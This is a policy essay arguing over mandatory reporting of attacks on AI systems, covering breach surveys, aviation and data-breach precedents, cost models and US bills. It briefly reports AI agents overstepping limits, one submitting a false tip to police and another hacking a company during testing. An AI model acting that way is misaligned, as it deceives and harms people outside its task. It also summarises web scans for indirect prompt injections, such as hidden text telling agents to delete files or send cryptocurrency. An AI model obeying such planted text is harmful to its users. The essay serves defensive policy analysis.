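Official statisticians have better samples but ask less about AI. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which Ipsos conducted for the UK's science and technology department and the Home Office, covers a representative sample of British organisations. Of the businesses that identified a breach or attack, 40% had reported their most disruptive one to anybody outside the organisation. The department warns that the survey misses attacks that businesses did not identify or were unwilling to mention to an interviewer.

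The other 60% were not necessarily hiding anything serious. The median cost of a business's most disruptive breach was £0, and most incidents involved phishing. Few people would expect a shop to report every fake invoice. The figure is still useful because the government ran the survey and had no product to promote, and because it shows that it is normal not to report ordinary attacks.

The British survey's AI questions cover adoption and safeguards. About 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, and only 24% of those had security practices for managing its risks. The department does not appear to have asked how many businesses had suffered an attack on an AI system. Adding that question to next year's survey would produce the first such figure from a representative national sample. The government has also designed an *AI Cyber Security Survey* of businesses that are adopting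 at least one AI technology. The question would fit even better there, because a general survey reaches many companies with no AI to attack.

The direct evidence of concealment comes from vendors. HiddenLayer (2026) reports that 53% of respondents had withheld a breach report for fear of a backlash, although 85% supported mandatory disclosure. It also reports that 31% of organisations did not know whether they had suffered an AI security breach in the past year, which the company describes as "over a third". The sample size is uncertain, because HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* refers to more than 500 security professionals, while NHI Mgmt Group's *Agentic AI breach risk is rising fast, but are controls keeping up?* gives it as 250 IT and security leaders.

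A survey by another security company, VikingCloud, found something similar for cyberattacks in general. According to ProgramBusiness' *Cyber Breaches Go Unreported as AI-Driven Threats Surge, 2025 Report Finds*, 48% of security leaders had withheld information about a breach, and 22% had concealed five or more incidents. They mostly feared punishment by their boards and damage to the company's reputation or finances. The two vendors have similar incentives, so their surveys do not independently confirm each other. But few people would falsely confess to hiding a breach, so these answers are more credible than the same companies' counts of attacks. They are also consistent with the British finding that most businesses told nobody outside the company.

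### Counting hidden instructions on the web

Researchers can count one kind of attack, prompt injections on public web pages, without asking any victim. Two teams have searched for them in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

Google searched for well-known phrases such as "if you are an AI", had its Gemini model judge the intent of each match, and then had people check the results. The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not give the starting number, so the total is unknown. The malicious examples included attempts to steal data and commands to delete all the files on a user's machine, but most were crude. Google found few signs of attackers using the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025. Google sells both AI models and security services, so it has reasons to call the threat manageable and reasons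 to call it urgent.

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari and three colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 for 3,963 suspicious phrases, then reviewed the matches. Fewer than half were real injections, and the rest were in tutorials, news articles and similar text. The real injections were on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. Results from two other search services brought the total to roughly 15,300 injections.

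Most of those injections would not count as attacks by a stranger. In the Common Crawl set, 81% came from the website's own operator, and under 2% came from visitors' comments. Many operators wanted to protect their content from AI crawlers or find out whether a visitor was a bot, and the most common injection was an instruction to return random numbers. About 1,500 injections were meant to manipulate somebody's reputation, which is much closer to an attack.

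Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections worked. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, the highest success rate was 8%, for smaller models that received a page as plain text. The rate fell to about 1% or less when the models' input included the page's structure. The models were only asked to summarise a page, though, and attackers may have more to gain from targeting an agent that can spend money or open files.

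Both scans miss the email case, because nobody archives private inboxes. They also miss pages behind logins and injections in unfamiliar wording. Because they count attempts, they cannot show how many victims there were. More recent reports suggest that criminals are becoming more interested in these attacks. In July 2026 the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) described criminals developing tools for this kind of attack.

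### Governments' dependence on industry

Public bodies rely on many of the same companies. *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), opens with a table of two incidents. In one, an attacker with little skill used commercial AI services to exploit stolen passwords. In the other, an attacker used AI agents to test malware against security products. The table's source is listed as "GAO analysis of industry reporting".

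Both incidents are AI-enabled attacks. The report is about how attackers and defenders use AI, so the absence of attacks on AI systems from the table is not evidence that they are rare. GAO interviewed officials, academics and companies, held a meeting of experts that lasted several days, and could presumably have asked the agencies for cases of their own. But the table's source line shows that GAO took its main examples from what companies had chosen to publish. Several of its experts named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge.

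The same dependence can make limited evidence look broader than it is. The OECD's incident monitor has an entry, *AI-Driven Cyberattacks and Data Breaches Highlight Security Gaps* (2026), based on a survey by the security company Bitdefender. A researcher who cited both would appear to have two sources, one of them an intergovernmental body, even though both rest on the same vendor survey.

### Attacks that came to light late

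Early in 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's technology from a staff discussion forum. OpenAI told its employees and board that April, but did not tell the public or the FBI. The New York Times, which first reported the breach in July 2024, said the intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI's executives saw no need for an announcement because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners, and they believed the intruder was a private individual with no links to a foreign government.

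Those reasons are understandable, but other developers lost more than a year in which they could have checked what their staff were posting in similar forums. OpenAI had detected the intrusion and knew what the intruder had taken, so it only had to report it. California's law would not require a report of the same event today, because the intruder took no model weights and nobody was hurt.

Copying has also come to light through the press. In January 2025 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they suspected of links to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface the previous autumn. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other developers of copying, and chose to publish its evidence. An authority that had promptly received both sets of evidence might have been able to tell whether the same accounts, payment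 methods or networks were involved.

A lawsuit can also determine when a company discloses an attack. In July 2024, Microsoft discovered that people were using stolen customer keys to access its Azure OpenAI service and produce content that Microsoft prohibits. It sued in December and announced the case in January 2025. Publicity could have warned the defendants, which is a plausible reason to delay a public announcement but also a reason to tell an authority in confidence.

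Developers may depend on a supplier to tell them that their own secrets are at risk. In 2026 the tampered LiteLLM package led to a breach at Mercor, which supplies data to AI developers. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* reports fears that the breach exposed several leading laboratories' methods for preparing training data. Those methods may be very valuable to a competitor, but Mercor would hold the logs that could show whether anyone took them. Meta paused its work with Mercor.

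The delays can be similar when an AI agent is the intruder rather than the target. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Fortune and The Business Times reported in October. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) cites an August Reuters story about another case, in which a Meta model hacked another company during testing. Reuters had picked up the story from the news site The Information.

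### Perhaps there is little to report

Governments may hear of few serious attacks because few take place, in which case a reporting duty would mainly produce paperwork. Pustozerova and colleagues, who want better reporting, acknowledge that relatively few incidents have been documented in practice, despite a large academic literature on attacks. Attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and compromised suppliers, because these take fewer resources and work more reliably than an attack designed to fool a particular model. The crude injections Google reported and IBM's figures on badly configured cloud services both fit this explanation.

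The argument is convincing for elaborate attacks on a model's behaviour but much weaker for theft of its weights. An intruder can steal weights with a phishing email and a stolen password, so attackers' preference for simple methods gives no reason to think such thefts are rare. The argument may also be going out of date, because an agent with access to files and payments is worth more to a criminal than a chatbot without that access. Pustozerova and colleagues themselves consider the more sophisticated attacks worth preparing for, because the damage could be great.

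An empty register would not show that there had been no attacks, because companies might have failed to detect them. Better evidence would have to come from cases that can come to light without the victim detecting and reporting them.

Bait is one source of such evidence. The leaks that Dragos found with its fake login keys suggest that a lack of reports doesn't always mean a lack of attacks, although such leaks are only one kind of attack. Researchers could plant similar bait in training data, agents' memories and files that look like model weights, at a random sample of willing companies. If hardly anyone touched the bait over a year, the case that many attacks stay hidden would be much weaker.

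Audits could measure underreporting directly. Investigators would examine the logs of, say, 200 randomly chosen companies that had reported no attacks on their AI systems. Finding one or two compromises would suggest that such companies have rarely been compromised, while finding 40 would suggest that a lack of reports is not reliable evidence of a lack of attacks. Investigators would have to count companies without good logs separately, because they couldn't rule out a compromise without records.

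Statisticians could also compare two lists of attacks from separate sources, such as an authority's confidential reports and the claims received by insurers. Biologists use this method, known as capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. If one list has n₁ attacks, the other has n₂, and m appear on both, the estimated total is:

N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m

Suppose the authority knows of 40 attacks, the insurers know of 50, and 20 are on both lists. The estimated total is then 100 attacks, with 70 on at least one list and 30 on neither. If only four were on both lists, the estimate would be 500, and most attacks would be on neither list. The method assumes that being on one list does not make an attack more likely to be on the other. Conspicuous attacks will tend to be on both, so the true total would probably be higher than the estimate. The estimate would also miss most attacks that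 nobody detected.

To learn how many attacks go unnoticed, companies could let professional testers attack their AI systems without warning the security staff, then count how many attacks the staff noticed. The testers would know the total because they carried out the attacks. Results from a few dozen companies would replace the invented 40% in the worked example with a measured share, at least for the kinds of attack the testers tried.

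## The argument for mandatory disclosure, premise by premise

Legislators will probably have to decide whether to require reports before anyone has measured how many attacks go unreported. The argument for a legal duty has five premises:

1. Developers and deployers of AI systems know of attacks that others need to know about.
2. Left alone, they report too few of them.
3. A legal duty would bring out the missing information.
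4. Somebody could act on it.
5. The gain would outweigh the cost.

The argument needs all five premises. Public debate has mostly been about whether companies report too little and whether a duty to report would burden them too much. Experience in other fields suggests that whether anyone uses the reports matters at least as much.

### What companies know

Arnold and Llerena see a major gap between what AI companies and governments understand about the technology, and think real incidents can settle disagreements that argument alone cannot. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national database of AI incidents, says in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that companies are more likely to find the common cause of similar incidents if they can see several of them.

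In 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood an air traffic controller and narrowly missed a mountain while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The United pilots had told their company about their near miss, but there was no mechanism for sharing the information with other airlines, according to a NASA presentation (2021).

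The employer in the email case may be in United's position, since the same message could work on other companies' assistants. But companies can only share what they know. In 2014 criminals stole 56 million payment card numbers from Home Depot over several months, and the retailer apparently learned of it when a journalist broke the story, as Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) recount in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*. Sceptics can add that companies would learn nothing from another report of phishing or a stolen password. That is a good reason to doubt the premise for routine break-ins, but companies could use the details of a poisoned package, a new injection method or a theft of model weights to decide what to check in their own systems.

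### Why a company may stay silent

Laube's *Cyber Risk Information Sharing with Authorities* describes security as a race for information between attackers and defenders. Defenders often share less than would be best for society, because each considers only its own interests.

For example, suppose a company discovers that someone has hijacked its AI assistant in a new way. If it reports the attack, it gains 1 from the authority's advice but loses 3 through legal risk, bad publicity and staff time. Other companies gain 5 because they can block the same attack.

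- For the company: 1 − 3 = −2
- For everyone together: 1 − 3 + 5 = 3

The company stays silent, although a report would be worth 3 overall. That total may be too low, because if part of the company's loss is customers who move to a rival, the rival gains much of what the company loses.

A liability shield, a law that stops people from using a report against the company that filed it, can make reporting worthwhile for the company without a legal duty to report. Suppose expected lawsuits and penalties account for 2.5 of the company's reporting cost of 3. The shield reduces that cost to 0.5, so the company gains 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and reports voluntarily. The shield works only if it removes more than 2 of the 3. If legal risk accounts for only 1.5 and the rest is mostly embarrassment, the company still loses 0.5 by reporting and will stay silent unless the authority also keeps the report confidential.

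A broad liability shield could deprive victims of compensation. A narrower one would cover only the report and let victims sue over the attack if they can prove their case from other evidence. The US information-sharing act of 2015 offers roughly this kind of protection, but it has lapsed repeatedly, which makes it hard for companies to rely on.

Some people think companies have enough reason to disclose voluntarily. Lenard and Rubin, who criticised data breach laws, argued that companies could use voluntary notices to stand out from competitors, and that the market would reward them if customers cared. Jeanmarie thinks reporting can reduce legal risk, because a company that took part in industry-wide monitoring and made improvements can show a court that it acted reasonably. But Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who is sceptical of broad reporting rules, told Bloomberg Government that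 reporting could lead to litigation. His worry seems more realistic for a company deciding whether to file its first report, since it would have evidence of a failure before it had any evidence of improvement. The security leaders who admitted in surveys to withholding breach reports evidently did not expect to be rewarded for disclosing them.

The best evidence that a duty to report may be unnecessary comes from American aviation. After the 1974 crash, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots, controllers and mechanics report voluntarily. It received more than 100,000 reports in 2023, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. People who report can get immunity from penalties if they meet conditions listed in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, which include reporting within ten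 days and having no proven violation in the previous five years.

Immunity encourages pilots to report their mistakes because they might otherwise be punished for them. A developer whose model weights are stolen has often broken no law, so immunity gives it little reason to report the theft. Immunity would probably do more for an employer whose AI assistant leaked personal data, because that employer could face lawsuits and regulatory action.

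### Whether a duty would produce reports

Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, want mandatory reporting of AI incidents alongside voluntary reports and reports from the public. Their most striking figures come from New York hospitals, where the state's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003. A national voluntary system received 176 reports from the state over a similar period. The ratio of 63 to 1 exaggerates the effect of mandatory reporting, because the voluntary system collected "sentinel events", which involve death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm, and the state's list was probably broader. But these definitions probably don't explain the whole difference.

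Dixon and Frase also cite car crashes. Between 2016 and 2021, the US road safety agency investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driving assistance. After it ordered manufacturers to report such crashes in 2021, it recorded 522 in less than two years. This comparison is weaker than the one from hospitals, because an investigation takes far more work than a report and more cars had driving assistance in the later period.

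The evidence from US securities law is less encouraging. A duty to disclose material cyber incidents took effect in December 2023, and the law firm Paul Hastings examined 75 disclosures that 48 listed companies made between then and October 2024. Disclosed incidents rose by 60%, according to IT Brew's *SEC cyber rule brought more disclosures in first year* (2025), but the filings gave little detail. Fewer than 10% addressed the incident's material impact, according to CyberScoop's *Study finds ‘significant uptick’ in cybersecurity disclosures to SEC*, although the rule was introduced because investors need to know about that impact.

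The rise may also be smaller than it looks. About 20 companies disclosed an incident between the rule's adoption in July 2023 and its start date that December, according to the Daily Journal, or roughly four a month. The 48 companies in the law firm's sample come to between four and five a month after the rule took effect. Companies may have started to adjust as soon as the regulator adopted the rule, which would hide part of its effect. The duty seems to have produced somewhat more notices but not much more information. An AI law that asks only for a "short and plain statement", as California's does, could easily have the same result.

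In August 2001, Denmark made it illegal for aviation staff not to report safety problems. It also banned the aviation authority from disclosing the reports and barred prosecution of people based on what they had reported. Reports of flight problems then rose by more than 75%, and the authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003).

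The rise does not show what the duty achieved by itself, because Denmark introduced the protections at the same time. The rise also started from a low point. *Learning from Incidents*, by Christensen (2007) of the Danish aviation authority, explains that a freedom-of-information request forced the authority to reveal reports in 1997, and that by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level. If the 75% rise is measured from a year as bad as 1998, it brought reporting back to only about 88% of the 1996 level. Part of the rise may therefore have been a recovery from a loss of trust. Air traffic reports, about a quarter of the 2002 total, are better evidence of new information, because they included many events that nobody had reported before.

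### Fines, audits and the incentive not to look

Laube and Böhme (2015), in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, doubt that companies would comply with a duty to report without enforcement. In the earlier example, the company loses 2 by reporting. If the authority discovers one in ten concealed attacks, the fine has to exceed 20 to make reporting cheaper than concealment. At the same discovery rate, Illinois's maximum fine of $1 million for a first failure amounts to an expected $100,000, so a developer that considered only money would hide any incident that would cost it more than that to report.

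A fine large enough to deter companies from hiding attacks will also penalize companies that never noticed them, because an auditor who finds an unreported attack usually cannot tell which happened. In Laube and Böhme's model, it may be difficult to find a level of punishment at which the law benefits society, even on optimistic assumptions about how much the reports help.

Real companies are less calculating than the ones in the theoretical model. Many obey reporting laws because their lawyers insist, and a manager who wants to hide the theft of an AI model has to trust every engineer who knows about it to keep quiet. But it is hard to tell whether a company hid an attack or didn't know about it, and companies' poor logs of AI use make it harder. A reporting requirement works much better if companies must also keep logs.

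A different objection is that companies will stop looking for what they would have to disclose. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) supports this objection with a formal model in which a company can pay to learn how much harm its product causes. Under voluntary disclosure, the company can advertise good news and suppress bad news. If it has to publish both, the information is worth less to it, so fewer companies pay to get it.

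To illustrate how large the effect can be, suppose a company earns (10 − h)²/4 when customers expect its product to do harm h, and the true harm is equally likely to be 0 or 4.

- **Mandatory disclosure:** If the company does not investigate, customers expect the average harm of 2 and it earns 16. If it investigates, it earns 25 or 9 with equal probability, or 17 on average. Investigating is worth 1.
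- **Voluntary disclosure:** Customers who hear nothing suspect bad news. Suppose they expect a harm of 3, so that a silent company earns 12.25. A company that investigates earns 25 if the news is good and keeps quiet if it is bad, for an average of about 18.6. Investigating is worth about 6.4.

The extra investigation can make voluntary disclosure better for society, even though customers never hear the bad news.

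This is a serious argument about product testing, but it applies only partly to attacks. In the model, the information is useful to a company only because it affects sales, whereas a company looks for intruders mainly to remove them, which it would want to do under any reporting rule. The effect also depends on customers' reactions, so confidential reporting largely avoids it. Using a different model, *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) finds the opposite effect, with companies that must share information spending too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them.

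Badly drafted rules could still discourage companies from looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty applies only to what a company finds in a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, companies have a reason to skip it or do it badly. Companies would likewise have a reason not to keep logs if a law required them to report what their logs revealed but made keeping logs optional. With a minimum standard for logs, the objection is weak against confidential reporting, though stronger against publication.

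### Whether anyone could act on the reports

United reported a near miss in 1974, but its warning was not passed on. The FAA also said it did not know what to do with the information, according to the pilots' association AOPA. A state agency with no AI specialists could easily have the same problem with a report of a new method of stealing model weights. Arnold and Llerena, who favour a duty to report, accept that society would then bear the burden of reporting and get little in return.

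The system that grew out of the crash shows what a capable recipient can do with incident reports. NASA staff screen them, remove identifying details and send out alerts, including 243 in 2023. Pilots' reports also led to the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight. Hospital reports helped New York State write new procedures in 2001 to prevent operations on the wrong patient or body part. Dixon and Frase note that such errors fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003, although a change that small could be due to chance.

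Denmark's aviation records show that incident reports are useful but hard to interpret. Analysts noticed many cases of private aircraft straying onto runways, traced them mainly to one airport with a complicated layout, and ran a safety campaign in autumn 2002. Christensen gives the yearly totals from 2002 to 2006 as 23, 52, 31, 18 and 9. Reported cases more than doubled the year after the campaign, perhaps because pilots had learned to report them, then fell by more than 80% by 2006. A government that judged its AI reporting law by the first year's figures might similarly mistake an increase in reporting for an increase in attacks.

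Laws on data breaches provide a larger test. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from all 50 US states between 2002 and 2009, grouped by half-year. States adopted their laws at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in states with and without a law while accounting for national trends, lasting differences between states, and factors such as income and unemployment. The published version reports that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. An earlier draft reported 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%. According to Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, a still earlier analysis, of data up to 2007, found a reduction of only about 2%.

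Later studies disagree about whether there is any effect. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Greenwood and Vaaler, 2023) found no fall in the number or size of breaches, and no fall in misuse of the data over the longer term. The number of breaches is an awkward measure because a new law makes companies reveal breaches they would previously have kept quiet, but that doesn't obviously explain the result on misuse. Greenwood and Vaaler suggest that inconsistent state standards and poor public access to the information may explain the lack of effect.

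Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, offers a way to reconcile the findings by separating provisions that other researchers had lumped together. Kesari compared each state with a weighted mix of other states, chosen to resemble it before its law changed. Basic notice to consumers reduced reports of identity theft by about 3–5%, and a requirement to notify state regulators reduced them by about 10%. But laws that made companies disclose even breaches they considered low-risk increased reports by about 5%.

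The finding on regulators is the most relevant to AI and supports giving reports to an authority that can investigate. It does not show that keeping those reports secret works, because these companies also had to tell consumers, and some regulators publish the notices they receive.

The size of the effect does not carry over to AI. People who receive breach notices often ignore them. Romanosky and colleagues report that 44% of identity theft victims in one survey had ignored breach notices, and that fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected by a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint took up free credit monitoring. Reading warnings is part of a security team's job, so a report about a poisoned package should lead to more action than a letter about a stolen card number. But governments have no count of harm from attacks on AI comparable to identity theft complaints, so they would find it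 much harder to tell whether a disclosure duty had worked.

### Trivial reports and unfixed flaws

Thierer fears that sweeping requirements would produce mostly unnecessary information, and wants reporting to focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. Kesari's result for low-risk breaches fits this fear, but it may instead be that people who receive more notices become more aware of identity theft and report it more often, even if it doesn't happen more often.

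Aviation shows that an agency can handle a large volume of reports if it has the staff. NASA issued about one alert for every 400 reports it received in 2023, and in Denmark a specialist read every report, at an average of 308 a month. An agency without such staff would be overwhelmed, as the organisations that handle software flaws are beginning to be. Thierer's worry is therefore justified for a broad duty with a vague trigger, but it applies much less to a duty to report stolen weights or a confirmed compromise of a widely used package, since those events should be rare and easy to recognise.

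Another worry is that reports will help attackers. Ben Colman, who runs the deepfake detection company Reality Defender, answers that when companies hide incidents, only the attackers know about them. This is a good reply when the method is already circulating among criminals, but it is less persuasive when only one attacker knows a new way to hijack an assistant and nobody has a fix, because publishing the method would teach it to everyone else.

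The authority could instead confidentially warn companies that run similar assistants, so that they can switch off the vulnerable feature until the flaw is fixed. If the public needs to know that an attack happened, it can usually learn that without learning the method. So the objection rules out publishing technical details promptly, but not a duty to report them to an authority. A collection of attack methods that still work would be worth stealing, which is a reason for the authority to collect only the details it needs and protect them well.

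### Whether the gain is worth the cost

The earlier example assumed that others always save 5 when a company reports. If the report helps them only with probability q, its value to everyone is:

1 − 3 + 5q

This is positive only if q is above 0.4, so a report that costs the company 3 has to help others more than 40% of the time. If confidentiality and a legal shield cut the cost to 1, the company's own gain covers it, and any help to others is a net gain. These sums leave out the cost of the authority's staff, which would be the same whether or not the reports were useful.

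The example also reveals a tension in the case for a duty, because protections that make reporting less burdensome also make companies more willing to report voluntarily, which weakens the need for a duty. A duty would still apply to companies that find reporting unusually burdensome or have careless managers. It would also make the reports more complete, which matters for statistics even when each report is unremarkable.

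Romanosky and colleagues estimated in their draft that breach laws saved about $87 million a year by reducing identity theft, with a range from $25 million to $150 million. They did not compare this with what companies spent on compliance. Fred Cate, a critic of breach notices whom they quote, argued that notices are too little if breaches cause harm and a needless expense if they do not. His argument depends on warnings preventing little harm. That may often be true for someone whose card number is already for sale, but a company warned about a poisoned package before installing it can avoid the harm completely.

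Companies can fairly complain that they already have too many reporting rules. Dixon and Frase list separate American duties for banks (within 36 hours), credit unions (within 72 hours), listed companies and critical infrastructure. A company already covered by such rules, like a bank whose AI assistant leaked customer files, would need only an extra question about AI on an existing form. But a privately owned developer in the stolen-weights case cannot use this objection, because it may have no American duty to report.

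Others fear that mandatory disclosure would destroy the trust on which voluntary sharing depends. Evidence from aviation shows fairly clearly that trust can collapse when reports are released or people involved in incidents are prosecuted. In Denmark, reports halved after the authority had to release them. In the Netherlands, prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers after an airliner had to abandon take-off at Schiphol airport in 1998 because another aircraft was crossing the runway. Reports then fell by 50%, according to the aviation journalist Moxon. Dekker and Laursen, who study safety reporting, describe the same pattern more generally: reports increase when systems become confidential and can stop when courts threaten to expose the people who made them.

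In these cases, exposure and punishment deterred people from reporting, and in Denmark reporting recovered under a legal duty. *Safety Culture* (Paylor, 2007) describes Britain's long-standing mandatory reporting of aviation incidents as the top layer of a wider non-punitive system, which most participants think works well. In the United States, NASA collects the reports instead of the FAA because the FAA enforces the rules. The programme's director said in 2012 that it had never breached a reporter's confidentiality in a million reports, according to the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA, 2012).

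The objection therefore applies to mandatory reports that go straight to prosecutors or the press, but not to mandatory reporting in general. However, aviation's protections mostly cover individuals who admit mistakes, while an AI reporting law would protect companies, some of which may have been negligent for years. Forgiving a tired air traffic controller in exchange for information is reasonable, but forgiving a wealthy developer that ignored repeated warnings is much harder to justify. It would therefore be better to ban the use of the report as evidence than to grant immunity for the conduct it describes.

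### What publication needs in addition

The five premises support confidential reports to a capable authority better than they support public disclosure. Public disclosure does more harm to the company, gives it more reason to conceal attacks, and may help attackers. To justify public disclosure, supporters need at least one more premise about what the public would do with the information.

Mandatory disclosure might improve security through accountability, because companies that feared public criticism would protect their systems better. Disclosure has had this effect elsewhere. Romanosky and colleagues cite research showing that when diners could see hygiene grades, restaurants became cleaner and fewer people got food poisoning. After US factories had to publish their toxic emissions, the companies whose share prices fell furthest cut their emissions the most.

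Restaurants and factories published regular figures that anyone could compare, whereas a notice of an attack describes a single event. A company with good detection may publish more notices than a careless competitor. Investors also seem to react weakly to disclosures. One study of security breaches found an average loss of 2.1% of market value within two days, another found a brief fall of 0.6% after privacy breaches, and Intelligize's *Cyber Disclosure Rules Yet to Cause Market Declines Once Feared* reports minimal losses after filings under the SEC's rule. Kesari concludes that provisions meant to punish companies through their reputations may even be counterproductive.

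McGregor, of the AI Incident Database, has a better argument for publishing *rates*. McGregor argues that people trust aviation because governments know how safe it is per mile, and that without similar statistics for AI, the public will blame responsible companies for the harm done by the worst one. Anonymous totals would meet much of the need for these statistics if the authority also knew how many AI systems were in use.

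Another possible premise is that customers would use the information to choose safer products. Hydari and colleagues tested this with debit card sales at 302 Home Depot stores over 20 weeks around the disclosure of the company's 2014 breach. Angry customers could switch most easily at the 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, Home Depot's main competitor. The researchers compared these with the other 114 and found no sign that the stores near a Lowe's lost sales.

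The result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The sales estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of more than 10%, although the figures for visits make a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. The design would also miss customers who stayed away from all Home Depot stores. And paint shoppers are a poor guide to how a hospital would choose an AI supplier, because a hospital has staff to assess security and could make reporting a condition of the contract. But the supplier can notify existing customers privately, so only prospective customers need a published report, which must include the product's name and whether the supplier has fixed the problem.

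The most persuasive argument for publishing reports is that outside researchers would learn from them. Arnold and Llerena found that many of the best questions about the Hugging Face break-in came from academics, other companies' employees and sceptics online, most of whom would never see a confidential report. Researchers also don't usually need the facts within days. NASA publishes its aviation reports after removing identifying details, and users search the database up to 36,000 times a year, according to NASA (2021). Denmark publishes a yearly anonymised summary, to which it later added its analysis and the authority's response.

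Because there are so few frontier developers, delaying publication would help more than removing the victim's name. In the stolen-weights case, other thieves could learn a way in from an account published the day after the theft. If the same account came out a year later, once the developer and its competitors had closed that route, it would do little harm and security teams could learn a good deal from it.

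## Designs for a reporting duty

By December 2026, members of Congress had written several bills that would change how the government learns of AI incidents, and researchers had published other designs. None of the bills had become law. The designs differ in who must report, what triggers a report, how soon it is due, and what the recipient may do with it.

### The bills and the other proposals

U.S. Senator Warner's July 2026 bill would keep incident reporting voluntary. Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give designated developers seven days to report to the Commerce Department. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give them 72 hours. Its lead sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced it in the House on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee.

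Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) groups the revision with two newer texts, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and the MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act would make incident reporting mandatory, but the announcement of its outline (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) gives no trigger or deadline. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have set a uniform national standard, but none of these three texts would override stronger state laws, so a developer might have to report the same incident to the federal government and several states.

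Outside Congress, Ortega (2025) proposes a 24-hour reporting duty modelled on nuclear power, aviation and laboratory safety in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025), a Social Science Research Council brief, proposes that listed companies file public notices of AI incidents. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), written for the Federation of American Scientists, sets out a design for a voluntary hub at NIST. The non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), wants the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, which would bring in reporting indirectly.

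| Proposal | Who reports | Trigger | First deadline | Recipient | Recipient's powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner bill | Anyone, voluntarily | An event that materially increases a risk | None | NIST | None over incidents |
| Moran bill | Developers that Commerce designates | Theft of weights or a credible attempt, evasion of human control, dangerous capabilities, some near misses | 7 days | Commerce Department | Subpoenas, inspections, fines |
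| FRONTIER Act, July text | Frontier developers; the public may | Unauthorised access to weights, loss of control, catastrophic harm, dangerous deception | 72 hours | Commerce Department, plus state attorneys general who opt in | Lawsuits for fines and court orders |
| Ortega | Providers of publicly released frontier systems | An event that weakens the provider's safety argument | 24 hours | A government agency | Containment, investigation, orders to improve security |
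| Arnold and Llerena | Frontier developers | Model theft, loss of control, surprising capabilities, security failures | Short notice first, details later | An authority able to act | Rulemaking, investigation |
| Dixon and Frase | AI companies must; anyone may | Harm linked to an AI system's behaviour | "Timely" | An independent outside body | A separate board investigates |
| Strauss and colleagues | Listed companies | An AI incident that matters to investors | 4 business days | SEC and the public | SEC enforcement |
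| Croxton and colleagues | Anyone, voluntarily | An AI incident or hazard as the OECD defines them | None | NIST | Follow-up enquiries |
| ARI | AI companies that CISA's pending rule covers | A substantial cyber incident | 72 hours, once the rule applies | CISA | Those in CISA's rule |

### Who has to report

The two House bills place the duty on developers of powerful models but select them differently. The July FRONTIER Act would cover developers that use more than a set amount of computing to train a model, which a company can check for itself. However, the regulator could only raise that threshold, so it could not add a dangerous model trained with less computing. Moran's bill would let Commerce set thresholds based on a model's capabilities and cover companies that modify someone else's model until it crosses one. Commerce would have 180 days to write those thresholds, and companies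 would probably dispute them.

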